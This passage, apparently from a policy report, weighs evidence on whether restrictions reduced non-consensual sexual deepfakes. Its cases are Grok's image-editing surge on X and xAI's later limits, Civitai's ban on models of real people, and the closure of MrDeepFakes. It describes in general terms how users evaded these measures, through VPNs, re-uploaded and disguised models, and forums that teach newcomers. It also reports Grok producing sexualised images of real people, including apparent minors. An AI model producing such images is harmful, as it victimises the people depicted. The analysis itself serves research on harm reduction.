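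More than half of the requests used similar or repeated phrases that served only to undress or degrade someone. CIR concludes that X could have blocked these phrases with little effect on other users, and then adapted the filter as people tried new wording. If so, a fairly narrow filter would have stopped many of the people who copied one another, though probably not the most persistent.

CIR also says that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse, but gives no percentage. It suspected that people had opened new accounts to avoid being held responsible, so it examined the 20 busiest. Six had joined X in 2025, while several others were much older. An account opened in the spring of 2025 could hardly have been created for a craze that began in December, and CIR does not compare the six with the share of new accounts on X overall. New accounts may have played some part,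 but there is no sign that they drove the surge.

### Limits on editing real people

On 14 January, X announced two further restrictions (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied worldwide, including to paying subscribers. X would also block users, based on their location, from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing where such images are illegal.

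According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then stopped responding to most requests on X to put women in bikinis, but it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The location-based blocks relied on users' apparent locations. Of the 20 busiest accounts in CIR's sample, four seemed to be in the United States and only one in Britain. Another listed its location as the United States but had connected through the Russian version of X's app. CIR took this as a possible sign of a VPN, which can hide a user's location.

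The announcement covered Grok on X but not the Grok app or website. Harrison Dupré writes that *Wired*, Bellingcat and The Verge reported on 15 January that the app and website still produced realistic nudes of real people, including for users in Britain. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes their images as far more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexual material from Grok Imagine that seemed to depict minors.

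xAI, now called SpaceXAI, eventually restricted the app and website as well. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said in October 2026 that the company had blocked people from using them to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom places this change around the opening of its investigation in January but gives no exact date, so some of the reporters' tests may have come first. SpaceXAI later stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools.

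These filters do not seem to have been reliable. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images even when told that the person had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok still hosted such material. Some of it might have dated from before the restrictions, so this report is weaker evidence about the filters than a new test would be.

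Regulators could fill some of the gaps, but they have published few findings. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes a plan for Ofcom staff to test Grok on X with their own accounts in February and March. Ofcom's October update gives no results. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional decision against X. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom could not investigate images created in the separate Grok service because British online safety law did not fully cover chatbots.

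The European Commission's investigation had also reached no outcome by 3 December, according to Vergnolle. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

### Did output on X fall?

Abuse of xAI's image tool almost certainly fell a great deal. Conger and colleagues say the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics reports that the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

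If verified users had continued at their earlier rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. If the share of revealing images had also fallen from 50% to 10%, about 4% of the original number of revealing images would have remained. This is a rough illustration, because some people probably did subscribe and the late-December sample mostly predates the peak.

It is harder to say how much of the drop each restriction caused. AI Forensics took its second sample around the time of the announcement on 14 January, so much of the fall in revealing images may have come before the announcement. X may have added filters before announcing them, as AI Forensics suspects, or paying users may have asked for different things. The craze could also have started to fade without any restriction, and there is no control series to show how quickly it would have faded. But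 fading interest cannot explain why Grok began to ignore requests it had recently fulfilled.

Some old images also stayed up after new ones became harder to make. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

### Did abuse rise elsewhere?

No published study seems to have followed Grok's users after the restrictions, and the evidence about each possible destination is weak.

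For X users, the easiest move was to Grok's own app or website. Desmarais (2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the content it analysed from Grok users in mid-January. Some of those users may have moved from X. However, xAI had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the previous summer, so sexual material may have been just as common before the paywall. To detect displacement, researchers would need the number of sexual deepfakes made on the app and website before and after the paywall, which only xAI could supply.

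Evidence about rival closed services consists mostly of tests. When reporters tried Google's Gemini, it rejected one request but eventually produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, according to IBTimes UK. A determined user might therefore get some suggestive images from Gemini, but the test doesn't show how many former Grok users tried. CIR considers ChatGPT and Google's image tools much less visibly abused than Grok, though neither posts its images automatically to a social network, so abuse would be harder to see.

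Nudify apps were also easy to find. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking whether readers have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. People whom Grok refused could therefore have learned of alternatives without leaving X. ISD's three-month total for nudify-site traffic is too coarse to show whether those people used the alternatives.

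Repeating Oh's 24-hour count in late January might have revealed even a small amount of displacement to the five comparison sites, but no second count seems to have appeared. If Grok had stopped making all 6,700 sexualised images an hour and 2% of them had moved to those sites, they would have gained 134 an hour. That would have nearly tripled their output if the original 79 an hour was the total for all five, or raised it by about a third if 79 was the average for each.

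No comparable baseline exists for open-weight models during the surge. Dark-web forum users had mostly avoided Grok, so the people most likely to have moved to open-weight models were ordinary X users, and nobody checked whether they began downloading models.

### Did easy access create new abuse?

Grok's posts increased 14-fold in a little over a week. Publicity grew on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that showed a huge audience what Grok could do. On 2 January he responded to the controversy with a laughing emoji. Access hardly changed on 31 December, because people could already use the editing feature. Harrison Dupré's timeline has it available for about a week before Musk's post, while The Independent dates it to 29 December. The increase therefore doesn't show that easy access created most of the abuse.

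Publicity would have mattered much less if the tool had been hard to use. People who saw the bikini picture could make a similar one of someone else with a single post, for free. If Musk had made his picture with a downloaded model, few of them would have installed the software to copy him. So the surge is good evidence that ease of use and publicity can together produce an enormous number of sexualised images, although it doesn't show how much each contributed.

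It is less certain that these images added to the total amount of abuse. Oh's comparison suggests they did, because the five other sites produced only 79 images an hour, too few to account for Grok's output even if all their users had switched. But her comparison probably covers only publicly displayed images or a different group of sites, because 79 an hour is tiny beside the traffic to nudify apps. ISD estimates that the ten busiest sites get 54 million visits a month, or about 75,000 an hour. If one visit in ten ended with a fake nude, those sites would make 7,500 an hour, more than Oh counted for Grok. Her comparison supports the claim that Grok was the largest visible source of such images, but not that it produced more than every private tool.

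Much of the abuse was probably new, judging by how people behaved. CIR found near-identical requests and signs of people joining in to harass the same targets, which suggests that many were imitating what they saw in public. A customer of a nudify app can make an image alone and keep it private. Someone who put a politician in a bikini on X because others were doing so may never have considered paying a website for a fake nude. This is an inference, because nobody has asked a representative group of these users what they would have done without Grok.

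If many users did take part on impulse, most should have been easy to stop, as Guerette's account of casual offenders would predict.

### Why the Grok restrictions are a poor test

A person who hit the paywall on 9 January could still make the same image, or a more explicit one, on Grok's website without an account. Even after 14 January, the quickest way to make such images was through another part of the same company's service. The restrictions therefore gave people little reason to try open-weight models. If researchers had found no rise in the use of open models that month, it would not have shown that people were unwilling to switch to them.

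The restrictions took away a public audience as well as a tool, and open models cannot easily replace that audience. Grok had posted the altered pictures publicly on X, often where the woman and her followers would see them. People who wanted to humiliate someone this way might therefore give up rather than switch to an open model. People who wanted a private nude had less reason to use the public account and could have been using the app all along, so they would have nothing to switch from. Neither group would provide much evidence about people whom a closed service refuses entirely.

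A rise in open-model abuse would also have been hard to interpret, because either the better video models of 2025 or the publicity about Grok could have caused it.

National blocks made a cleaner comparison possible. Kapoor reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. The blocks closed the app and website as well as the account on X, at least for people who did not hide their location. Researchers could have compared visits to nudify sites and model hubs from these countries with visits from similar countries that left Grok available. CIR suggested at the time that monitoring the effects would yield important lessons. The later limits for British users would be harder to study this way, because Britain's creation offence took effect in February and people may have stopped for fear of prosecution.

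## Where did models of real people go after Civitai banned them?

In May 2025 the model hub Civitai banned models of real people, and reporters and researchers have since found thousands of the banned models on other websites. Nobody seems to have studied where Grok's users went after its restrictions. Civitai's ban is evidence about closed services only by analogy, because it applied to files that people use with open-weight models.

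Civitai's ban is only loosely analogous to a chatbot starting to refuse requests. Civitai's users could download a model before the site deleted it and upload it to another hub, whereas a chatbot's users have no file to take elsewhere. Many Civitai users also already knew how to run the models. Both differences should make moving easier for them than for someone refused by ChatGPT, although that person could turn to a nudify app.

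Civitai also ran its own image generator, which people paid for in a site currency called Buzz. These users were more like chatbot users, and some may never have downloaded a model. Neither of the main studies of the period covered what they did after the ban.

### The rule changes of April and May

Civitai tightened its rules twice within a month. On 23 April 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and certain fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It still allowed models and images of real people but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them. Civitai was under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites.

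Civitai told its users in a notice about the loss of card payments that the new rules had not satisfied the payment processors. From 23 May, people could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai announced its ban on likenesses of real people on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) explained that new payment partners had made the ban a condition of further talks, and that the site had to finish the removals that week. The ban covered every real person and every kind of picture, however innocent, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law signed that week against sharing sexual deepfakes. It hoped to allow some likenesses again once the industry had agreed on a way to verify consent.

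404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". That prediction is hard to test because other things changed in May too. MrDeepFakes, the largest deepfake forum, closed, and people may have stopped sharing sexual deepfakes for fear of the new law.

### Copies on Hugging Face

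Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Other users had started organising an archive earlier in May, after the site hinted at further changes. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July their chat channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Some members shared a program that copied models in batches.

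The reporter worked from a list of deleted models supplied by Wagner and Cetinic, who had catalogued Civitai. The site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and he found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. If the total deleted was close to 50,000, at least one in ten of the banned models was publicly available there about two months after the ban. The share could be higher, because he may have missed some copies.

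The copies were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to use a separate website that matched each file to its old name and sample pictures. Members of the archiving group would have had little trouble with this, but someone who might once have come across a model of an actress while browsing Civitai would probably never see the copy.

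Hugging Face did not reply to several requests from 404 Media. Its ban on non-consensual sexual content does not explicitly cover models of real people, which can produce ordinary portraits as well as nudes. The vast majority of the copied models depicted female celebrities, though two depicted Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire.

About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models with openly pornographic file names, which broke the policy much more plainly. A Hugging Face spokesperson replied that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the models' addresses to Hugging Face, the company removed some of them but left others up, and it did not ban the handful of users who had uploaded much of the material.

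Civitai's rule changes cannot explain everything that Transformer found. One of the most serious examples, a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress, had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by late July, so it was uploaded in about March, before either change.

### The bulk copy of 24 April

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied a much larger group of models across eight hubs. It used 99 keywords to search for image models, then used GPT-5 to judge from their descriptions whether each offered something that at least one major hub prohibited or restricted. This produced 23,947 listings from October 2022 to May 2026. It counted different versions and copies on different hubs separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

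Only a small part of this total concerns sexual deepfakes. The categories overlap, because one model can belong to several.

| Category | Listings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Any sexual or nude content | about 18,100 | 76% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 | 38% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5% |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 4% |

The sexual category includes pornographic drawings of invented characters, and a model that copies a cartoon heroine counts as an infringement even if its pictures are innocent. The 935 likeness models are far fewer than the 50,000 that Civitai had deleted. Civitai's own ban probably explains much of the difference, since the researchers were still updating their data a year after it. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 sometimes missed real people's names, especially when an uploader had disguised them.

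The study is more informative about the April rules. April 2025 had more listings than any other month, and 61.87% of them were on an archive site, which lists models from other hubs and links to stored copies. Of the archive's April listings, 78.91% were models from Civitai that appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a "sudden mass migration" and suggest that the new rules influenced which platforms developers chose.

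Their figures also allow a rough estimate of its size. In April, 38% of new listings were not on the archive site. Civitai's 451 new listings were among these, so the archive must have added at least 730 that month, including about 580 on 24 April.

Wang and colleagues found that all 8,318 of the archive's listings were copies from other hubs, so the listings don't show that developers migrated from Civitai and took their models with them. People can copy a model without asking the person who made it, who may not have known about the copy and may have gone on using Civitai. When hundreds of copies appear on one site in a day, someone most likely imported them in bulk. A few people also stored many of the files. The archive linked to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by just 424 accounts, and two of the collections on Hugging Face held the same 9,982 files.

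The timing still suggests that the April rules prompted the bulk copy. It is less clear how many copies would have appeared anyway, because hubs also copy from one another to enlarge their collections. On one commercial hub, 93% of the listings that Wang and colleagues identified had come from Civitai.

Recorded new listings on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but this is not good evidence that the April rules had little effect. The researchers did not count listings as they appeared. They collected data until May 2026 and may have missed models that Civitai had deleted by then. If Civitai removed many of the models that people uploaded in early April, the original April figure was higher than 451, and the true fall was larger.

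The comparison is even less useful for judging the ban on models of real people, because most of the May uploads came before Civitai announced it on 22 May.

### How many banned models stayed available?

According to the study's abstract, 11.99% of the models remained accessible after bans. In the body of the paper, that figure is 997 of the 8,318 listings on the archive site, or about 4% of all 23,947.

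Even with the right denominator, the figure does not measure how often bans fail. That would require knowing how many models Civitai banned and how many of those were still available elsewhere. The 997 could be nearly all of the banned models in their categories or a small fraction, and they may include some that the uploaders deleted themselves. The other 7,321 listings on the archive site were not known to have disappeared from their original hubs, so most of the archive seems to have duplicated files that were still available at the source.

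404 Media came closer to answering this question by starting with the deleted models and looking for copies. Its figure, about 10%, happens to be similar, but the two percentages measure different things.

A model's availability on the archive site doesn't show that people use it there. The site's download counts are also weak evidence that many users moved. Its models averaged 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, but the archive mostly links to files on other hubs, so its figures probably include downloads from those hubs, many of them from before any ban. One model with more than 19 million downloads accounts for about a tenth of the archive's total.

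Researchers could check whether people used the banned likeness models less by comparing monthly downloads of the same files before and after May 2025. Civitai's records would supply the earlier counts. Later downloads would be harder to count because one collection on Hugging Face can hold thousands of unrelated files. Download counts would also miss continued use by the many people who already had the models they wanted.

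Wang and colleagues also found 3,930 of these models, including 151 that copy real people, offered by two companies that run them on their own servers, so users don't have to download anything. Someone who lost access to Civitai's generator could have switched to one of these companies, but neither publishes usage figures.

### The 4chan thread after the ban

The other main study, *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), draws on 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan thread about making sexual deepfakes. The researchers read the text but did not view or save any images. They labelled 400 posts by hand and the rest with software, recording what each writer was doing and which tools the post mentioned.

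Mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai banned models of real people in May. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban may have pushed file sharing onto 4chan, but they do not estimate how large the effect was.

They could not have done so with these data, because the collection begins on 9 June, 18 days after Civitai announced the ban. If mentions had already jumped in late May, or been just as common in April, the study would not show it. June is also incomplete, so even at a constant daily rate, July would have had 41% more mentions than the 22 days of June in the data. The fall after August suggests that something unusual happened that summer. But two months is a long delay for people who had lost access to their files in May, and in July 404 Media was publicising the copies on Hugging Face, which could also have prompted discussion.

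An exchange from July is more direct evidence. A member complained that since Civitai had banned celebrity LoRAs, people had to make new ones privately, and that he could not find any for two women. (The researchers paraphrase all posts to protect the people involved.) His complaint supports both sides of the argument about displacement, because some people were replacing the models they had lost, but he was going without two he wanted.

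The thread was a poor substitute for a hub with tens of thousands of searchable models. Its guides linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 women and no men, and many of the guides later disappeared. Medeiros and colleagues could match only 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) to a reply that fulfilled them. The real number is probably higher, because the software missed some replies and people may have answered in private, but most requests apparently went unfulfilled.

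Some of the sharing had moved to an encrypted messaging app. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the posts but a third of those that mentioned the app. A few said they used it for more extreme images or because they thought the new American law did not cover it.

### Members who teach newcomers

Someone who cannot get a ready-made model can learn to make one. In the 4chan thread, members who answered technical questions or shared guides wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but Medeiros and colleagues think these members are central to turning newcomers into makers of sexual deepfakes.

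Most of the thread was anonymous, so the evidence comes from 391 people who used names. Of these, 172 posted images they had generated, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role. Forty of the 71 (56%) had interacted with one of the teachers before posting their first image. One member asked for a guide, received it, thanked the teacher and later posted an image.

That example is fairly convincing, but the 56% figure is weaker evidence because the study does not compare these 71 people with named members who never made images. Those members may have talked to teachers just as often. Keen members are also more likely both to ask questions and to start making images, so the teaching may have sped up something that would have happened anyway. However, the researchers could not see contact from before June, so they may have missed some of the teaching.

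The ban could have had a harmful side effect if it led more people to learn to train LoRAs themselves. A downloaded LoRA of an actress can copy only that actress, but someone who knows how to train LoRAs can copy a neighbour or a classmate who never had a model on Civitai. When one newcomer asked how to make realistic images of people he knew, another member, who claimed to have made a model of every girl he knew, told him to follow the usual guide with photographs of the girl he wanted. The data don't show whether such advice became more common after the ban.

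Members of the thread also discussed closed services. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, at 11.7%. These mentions predate xAI's restrictions of January 2026. Some members were evidently interested in a closed service even though they had open-weight models and people willing to teach them. But a mention may be a complaint or a piece of news, so these figures do not show how often members used either model.

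### How far the two studies conflict

Wang and colleagues found that Civitai's new rules hardly reduced uploads, while Medeiros and colleagues found that its ban noticeably affected what people discussed. The two studies examined different rules and counted different things, so their findings may not conflict.

| | Wang and colleagues | Medeiros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule change | April limits on extreme content | May ban on real people |
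| What they counted | Listings on model hubs | Posts in a 4chan thread |
| Main subject | Sexual content and copyrighted characters | Sexual deepfakes of real people |
| Data from before the change | Yes | No |

Both could easily be right, because people can go on uploading pornographic cartoon models to Civitai while those who want models of actresses look elsewhere. The two groups of researchers also agree that files banned by one website tend to turn up on another, and 404 Media's search supports this.

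The two studies provide much less support for the claim that the ban failed to reduce sexual deepfakes. A model of an actress may remain available in a disguised file but attract far fewer users than it did on a popular, searchable site. The member who could not find two LoRAs is a small sign that scarcity mattered. Neither study measured how many deepfakes people made before and after May 2025, so although it is well documented that the files moved, it is only plausible that the abuse moved with them.

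### Payment processors

Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, in the same week that it lost card payments. Years of criticism had not led to a ban. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that another hub, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of the same pressure. People who made such models were running out of easy places to host them.

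This kind of pressure depends on what the processors will tolerate. In response to it, Civitai (2025) announced in October 2025 that its safe-for-work service would become a separate site that accepted card payments, while sexual content would stay on the main site.

Payment processors could also put pressure on the people who make models. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of the outside links in model descriptions led to sites where creators sell images, memberships or better versions of their models. One group of linked listings advertised a service that had completed 914 commissions, though it dealt mainly in pornography and copyrighted characters, not real people.

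Removing a financial incentive seems to have reduced promotion of one nudify app. Medeiros and colleagues also studied six Reddit forums, where users posted links to these apps and earned free credits if other people signed up. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel these credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. Some users switched to other apps.

Payment processors had less influence over Hugging Face than over Civitai, because Hugging Face has investors such as Google and Amazon and does not depend on selling image credits to hobbyists. The archivists copied Civitai's banned models there as a community project and shared them for free, so losing access to card payments would probably not have stopped them. Hugging Face could have made their work much harder by banning the few accounts that had uploaded most of the files.

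## Did closing the largest deepfake forum reduce deepfake sharing?

MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, closed on 5 May 2025, less than three weeks before Civitai banned models of real people. Two Princeton researchers then looked at three other websites and found no overall fall in sexual deepfakes, but large rises in some sections. It is much less certain that the closure caused those rises. Closing the website also differs from adding a filter to a chatbot, because members lost a place to share deepfakes and get help but kept the software they used to make them.

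### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes grew out of Reddit's ban of r/deepfakes, the community where people first gathered to make and discuss deepfakes. Reddit removed it in February 2018, about two months after it became active. MrDeepFakes opened eight days later, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023).

The new forum opened soon after Reddit's ban but was far quieter than r/deepfakes. From January 2020 to August 2021 it averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of the activity on r/deepfakes in January 2018, the subreddit's busiest month. In August 2018 one member complained that the community had lost many members because of bans by Reddit, Twitter and other sites. The comparison probably exaggerates the ban's effect, because r/deepfakes was new and journalists were writing about it, and some of that interest would have faded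 anyway. Timmerman and colleagues also counted only forum posts, leaving out the videos on the main part of the site.

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that MrDeepFakes grew rapidly after 2021, as did Google searches for deepfakes. By November 2023 the site had almost 43,000 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Members could also commission videos, at an average advertised price of $87.50. Beginners could get free technical help. About four in five questions received a reply, and half of those replies came within 3.4 hours. Reddit's ban may therefore have held the community back for about three years, but the community still grew later.

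### The closure and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In its closing notice, the site attributed the shutdown to the permanent loss of a "critical service provider" and of data, and said it would not return, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the underlying reason was unknown.

A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that they make it an offence to knowingly publish such an image or threaten to do so. A deepfake counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture. The maximum prison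 sentence for publishing is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*. Someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it to himself does not break this law.

The Act also requires websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it gave them until 19 May 2026 to prepare.

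*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the House vote and the closure as one event because the two came so close together. Its data end on 30 September 2025, so they cover the vote, the closure and the first months after the criminal offence took effect, but not the removal duties.

### Predicting deepfake posts from ordinary pornography

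To estimate what would have happened without the event, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the other pornographic categories on each site as a synthetic control. They gave each category a weight and added the weighted counts together:

predicted posts = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of posts in the first ordinary category in a given week, and w₁ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to one. A computer chooses the weights that make the mixture follow the deepfake category as closely as possible before 28 April, and they stay fixed after that. If the best mixture is 60% of one category and 40% of another, and these get 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week in July, the prediction for deepfakes that week is 1,400. The difference between the actual number and the prediction is the estimated effect of the event.

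The researchers collected weekly counts from November 2024 and did not download any images. They withheld the names of two of the three sites to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes and deepfakes of people who meet a fame requirement. Website B is an image board where users label their own posts. The third site is 4chan, where they studied a board for sexual requests. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts from that board and judged that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. The people in these requests were mostly private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

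The table gives the average weekly difference from the prediction in the 23 weeks after the House vote. A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Site and category | What they counted | Weekly difference | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
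| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Relative to each category's average weekly posts over the whole period, the gain was roughly half on Website A, a third on 4chan and a tenth in Website B's AI category.

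### The placebo test

A prediction of this kind never matches reality exactly, so a gap could appear by chance. To check, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro pretended that the event had affected each ordinary category in turn and repeated the calculation. For each category, they divided the average squared error after 28 April by the average squared error before it. A high ratio means the prediction was much less accurate after the event than before it.

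On Website A, the deepfake section had the highest ratio for posts among the 27 categories in the test. If the event had had no effect and every category were equally likely to rank first, the deepfake section would rank first one time in 27, a p-value of 0.037.

The 4chan result could not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. After Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro excluded boards with poor data or poor predictions, only ten remained, including the request board. The request board ranked first, but the lowest possible p-value with ten boards is 0.100. They mark the result as significant because it has the lowest p-value available. That seems generous, since a board that ranked first by luck would get the same p-value. The 4chan increase is the largest in the table, but it has the weakest statistical support of the five increases they call significant.

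Still, five of the seven series ranked first in their placebo tests, which is unlikely to be luck, even though some of the series are related. Something probably changed in these categories during 2025, but the placebo test cannot show what it was.

### Did the activity come from MrDeepFakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly redistributed deepfake activity across websites. This is true only if people who used MrDeepFakes, or would have used it, went to the other sites, but the researchers did not follow users from one site to another.

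Website A is the most plausible destination for MrDeepFakes users, because its deepfake section is also meant for fakes of well-known people. But that section began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April. MrDeepFakes closed in May, so the closure could not have caused this earlier gap.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that some users anticipated the law and moved early. Website A does not appear to honour removal requests, so it might well attract people who expected other sites to start deleting their posts. The researchers also point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with that date as the start of the event, the average gain in posts rose from 737.1 to 762.7 a week, and the gain in contributors fell from 111.2 to 102.7. Both gains still ranked first in the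 placebo test.

This backdating check shows that the increase on Website A doesn't depend on the choice of 28 April. It is weak evidence that the vote or the closure caused the increase, because any growth that started in March and continued would also pass. The error ratio for posts also rose from 79 to 635 when the researchers used the earlier date. We would expect this if the real break came in March, because the period before the event would no longer include weeks when the prediction was already failing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that they cannot separate the effect of the British deadline from that of anticipation of the American law.

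They reply that Website B and 4chan did not show a similar early rise. But the timing on those sites is also hard to interpret. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The outage affected every board, so the synthetic control accounts for some of it. However, the method assumes that the comparison categories had no major disruption, and all of them did. If people who wanted deepfakes returned to 4chan sooner than people who posted cartoons, the request board would look unusually busy. This could explain a gap in May more easily than one that lasted all summer.

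On Website B, posts in the AI category dipped slightly below the predicted level until mid-June, then climbed steeply until mid-July. This delay makes it less likely that users displaced from MrDeepFakes caused the climb, since the forum closed in early May and they probably wouldn't have needed six weeks to find another site. However, the number of newly active contributors did increase immediately after the closure.

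The gains also look too large to be only activity that moved from MrDeepFakes. From its opening to November 2023, MrDeepFakes averaged about 140 videos and 140 forum posts a week. Its rate in 2025 was probably higher, but the three sites together had over 4,000 more posts a week than predicted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not subtract the activity lost at MrDeepFakes. If they had, they would probably still have found a net increase in posts, though a one-line request on 4chan is not equivalent to a custom video.

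That makes the closure look even less effective, but it also weakens the case that sharing moved from MrDeepFakes to other sites, because most of the increase must have come from somewhere else. Over 23 weeks, Website A had about 2,560 more newly active contributors than predicted, while only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by November 2023. Some of the new contributors could be former MrDeepFakes viewers who had never posted, since MrDeepFakes had about 611,000 registered accounts. The people asking for fakes of classmates on 4chan are less likely to have come from MrDeepFakes, because its rules allowed only fakes of celebrities, even if moderators enforced them loosely.

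### Is ordinary pornography a fair comparison?

Improved AI tools are a rival explanation, and Hawkins and colleagues see them as one reason deepfake models spread. Better models would increase posts in a deepfake section but have little effect on a section of amateur photographs. Posts in a mixture of ordinary categories could therefore track deepfake posts closely for five months and then fall behind because a better generator came out. The same gap would appear if something such as British age checks reduced posts of ordinary pornography while people kept posting deepfakes at the same rate.

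Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that the comparison is reasonable because the categories share a website, so anything that affects the whole site should affect them all. They accept that they cannot rule out other causes.

The results from Website B fit the rival explanation fairly well. Its AI label covers anything people make with AI, which can include pictures of people who don't exist, and the site had introduced the label only recently. Growth in that category could reflect better tools or more users adopting the label. The "fakes" label, which is for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to the definition of a sexual deepfake. Posts with that label kept growing, but at close to the predicted level. If people had moved from MrDeepFakes to Website B in large numbers, this category should have grown more than predicted. However, users may have put deepfakes in the AI category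 and avoided the "fakes" and "celebrities" labels because of the new law. The researchers also raise the possibility of such a change in labelling.

A better control would be AI pornography of invented people, on a site that separates it from deepfakes of real people. Both would benefit from better generators, but the closure of MrDeepFakes and the new law should affect only the deepfakes.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their findings with research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two American laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed shortly after Congress passed those laws in 2018. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites, while arrests for prostitution and violence against women did not seem to change. The deepfake study has no comparable measure of offline harm, such as the number of victims who sought help.

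The study is good evidence that deepfake sharing did not quickly shrink overall after one famous site closed, even with a new law on the way. The closure may still have prevented some sharing, because without it MrDeepFakes might have kept growing while the other sites grew just as much. Some makers may also have quit and been replaced by newcomers, which the totals would not show. When forum members asked about a possible federal ban in 2024, one MrDeepFakes staff member replied that it would let him quit without feeling bad about it.

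### After the removal duties began

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal duties on 19 May 2026. The same day, it opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026).

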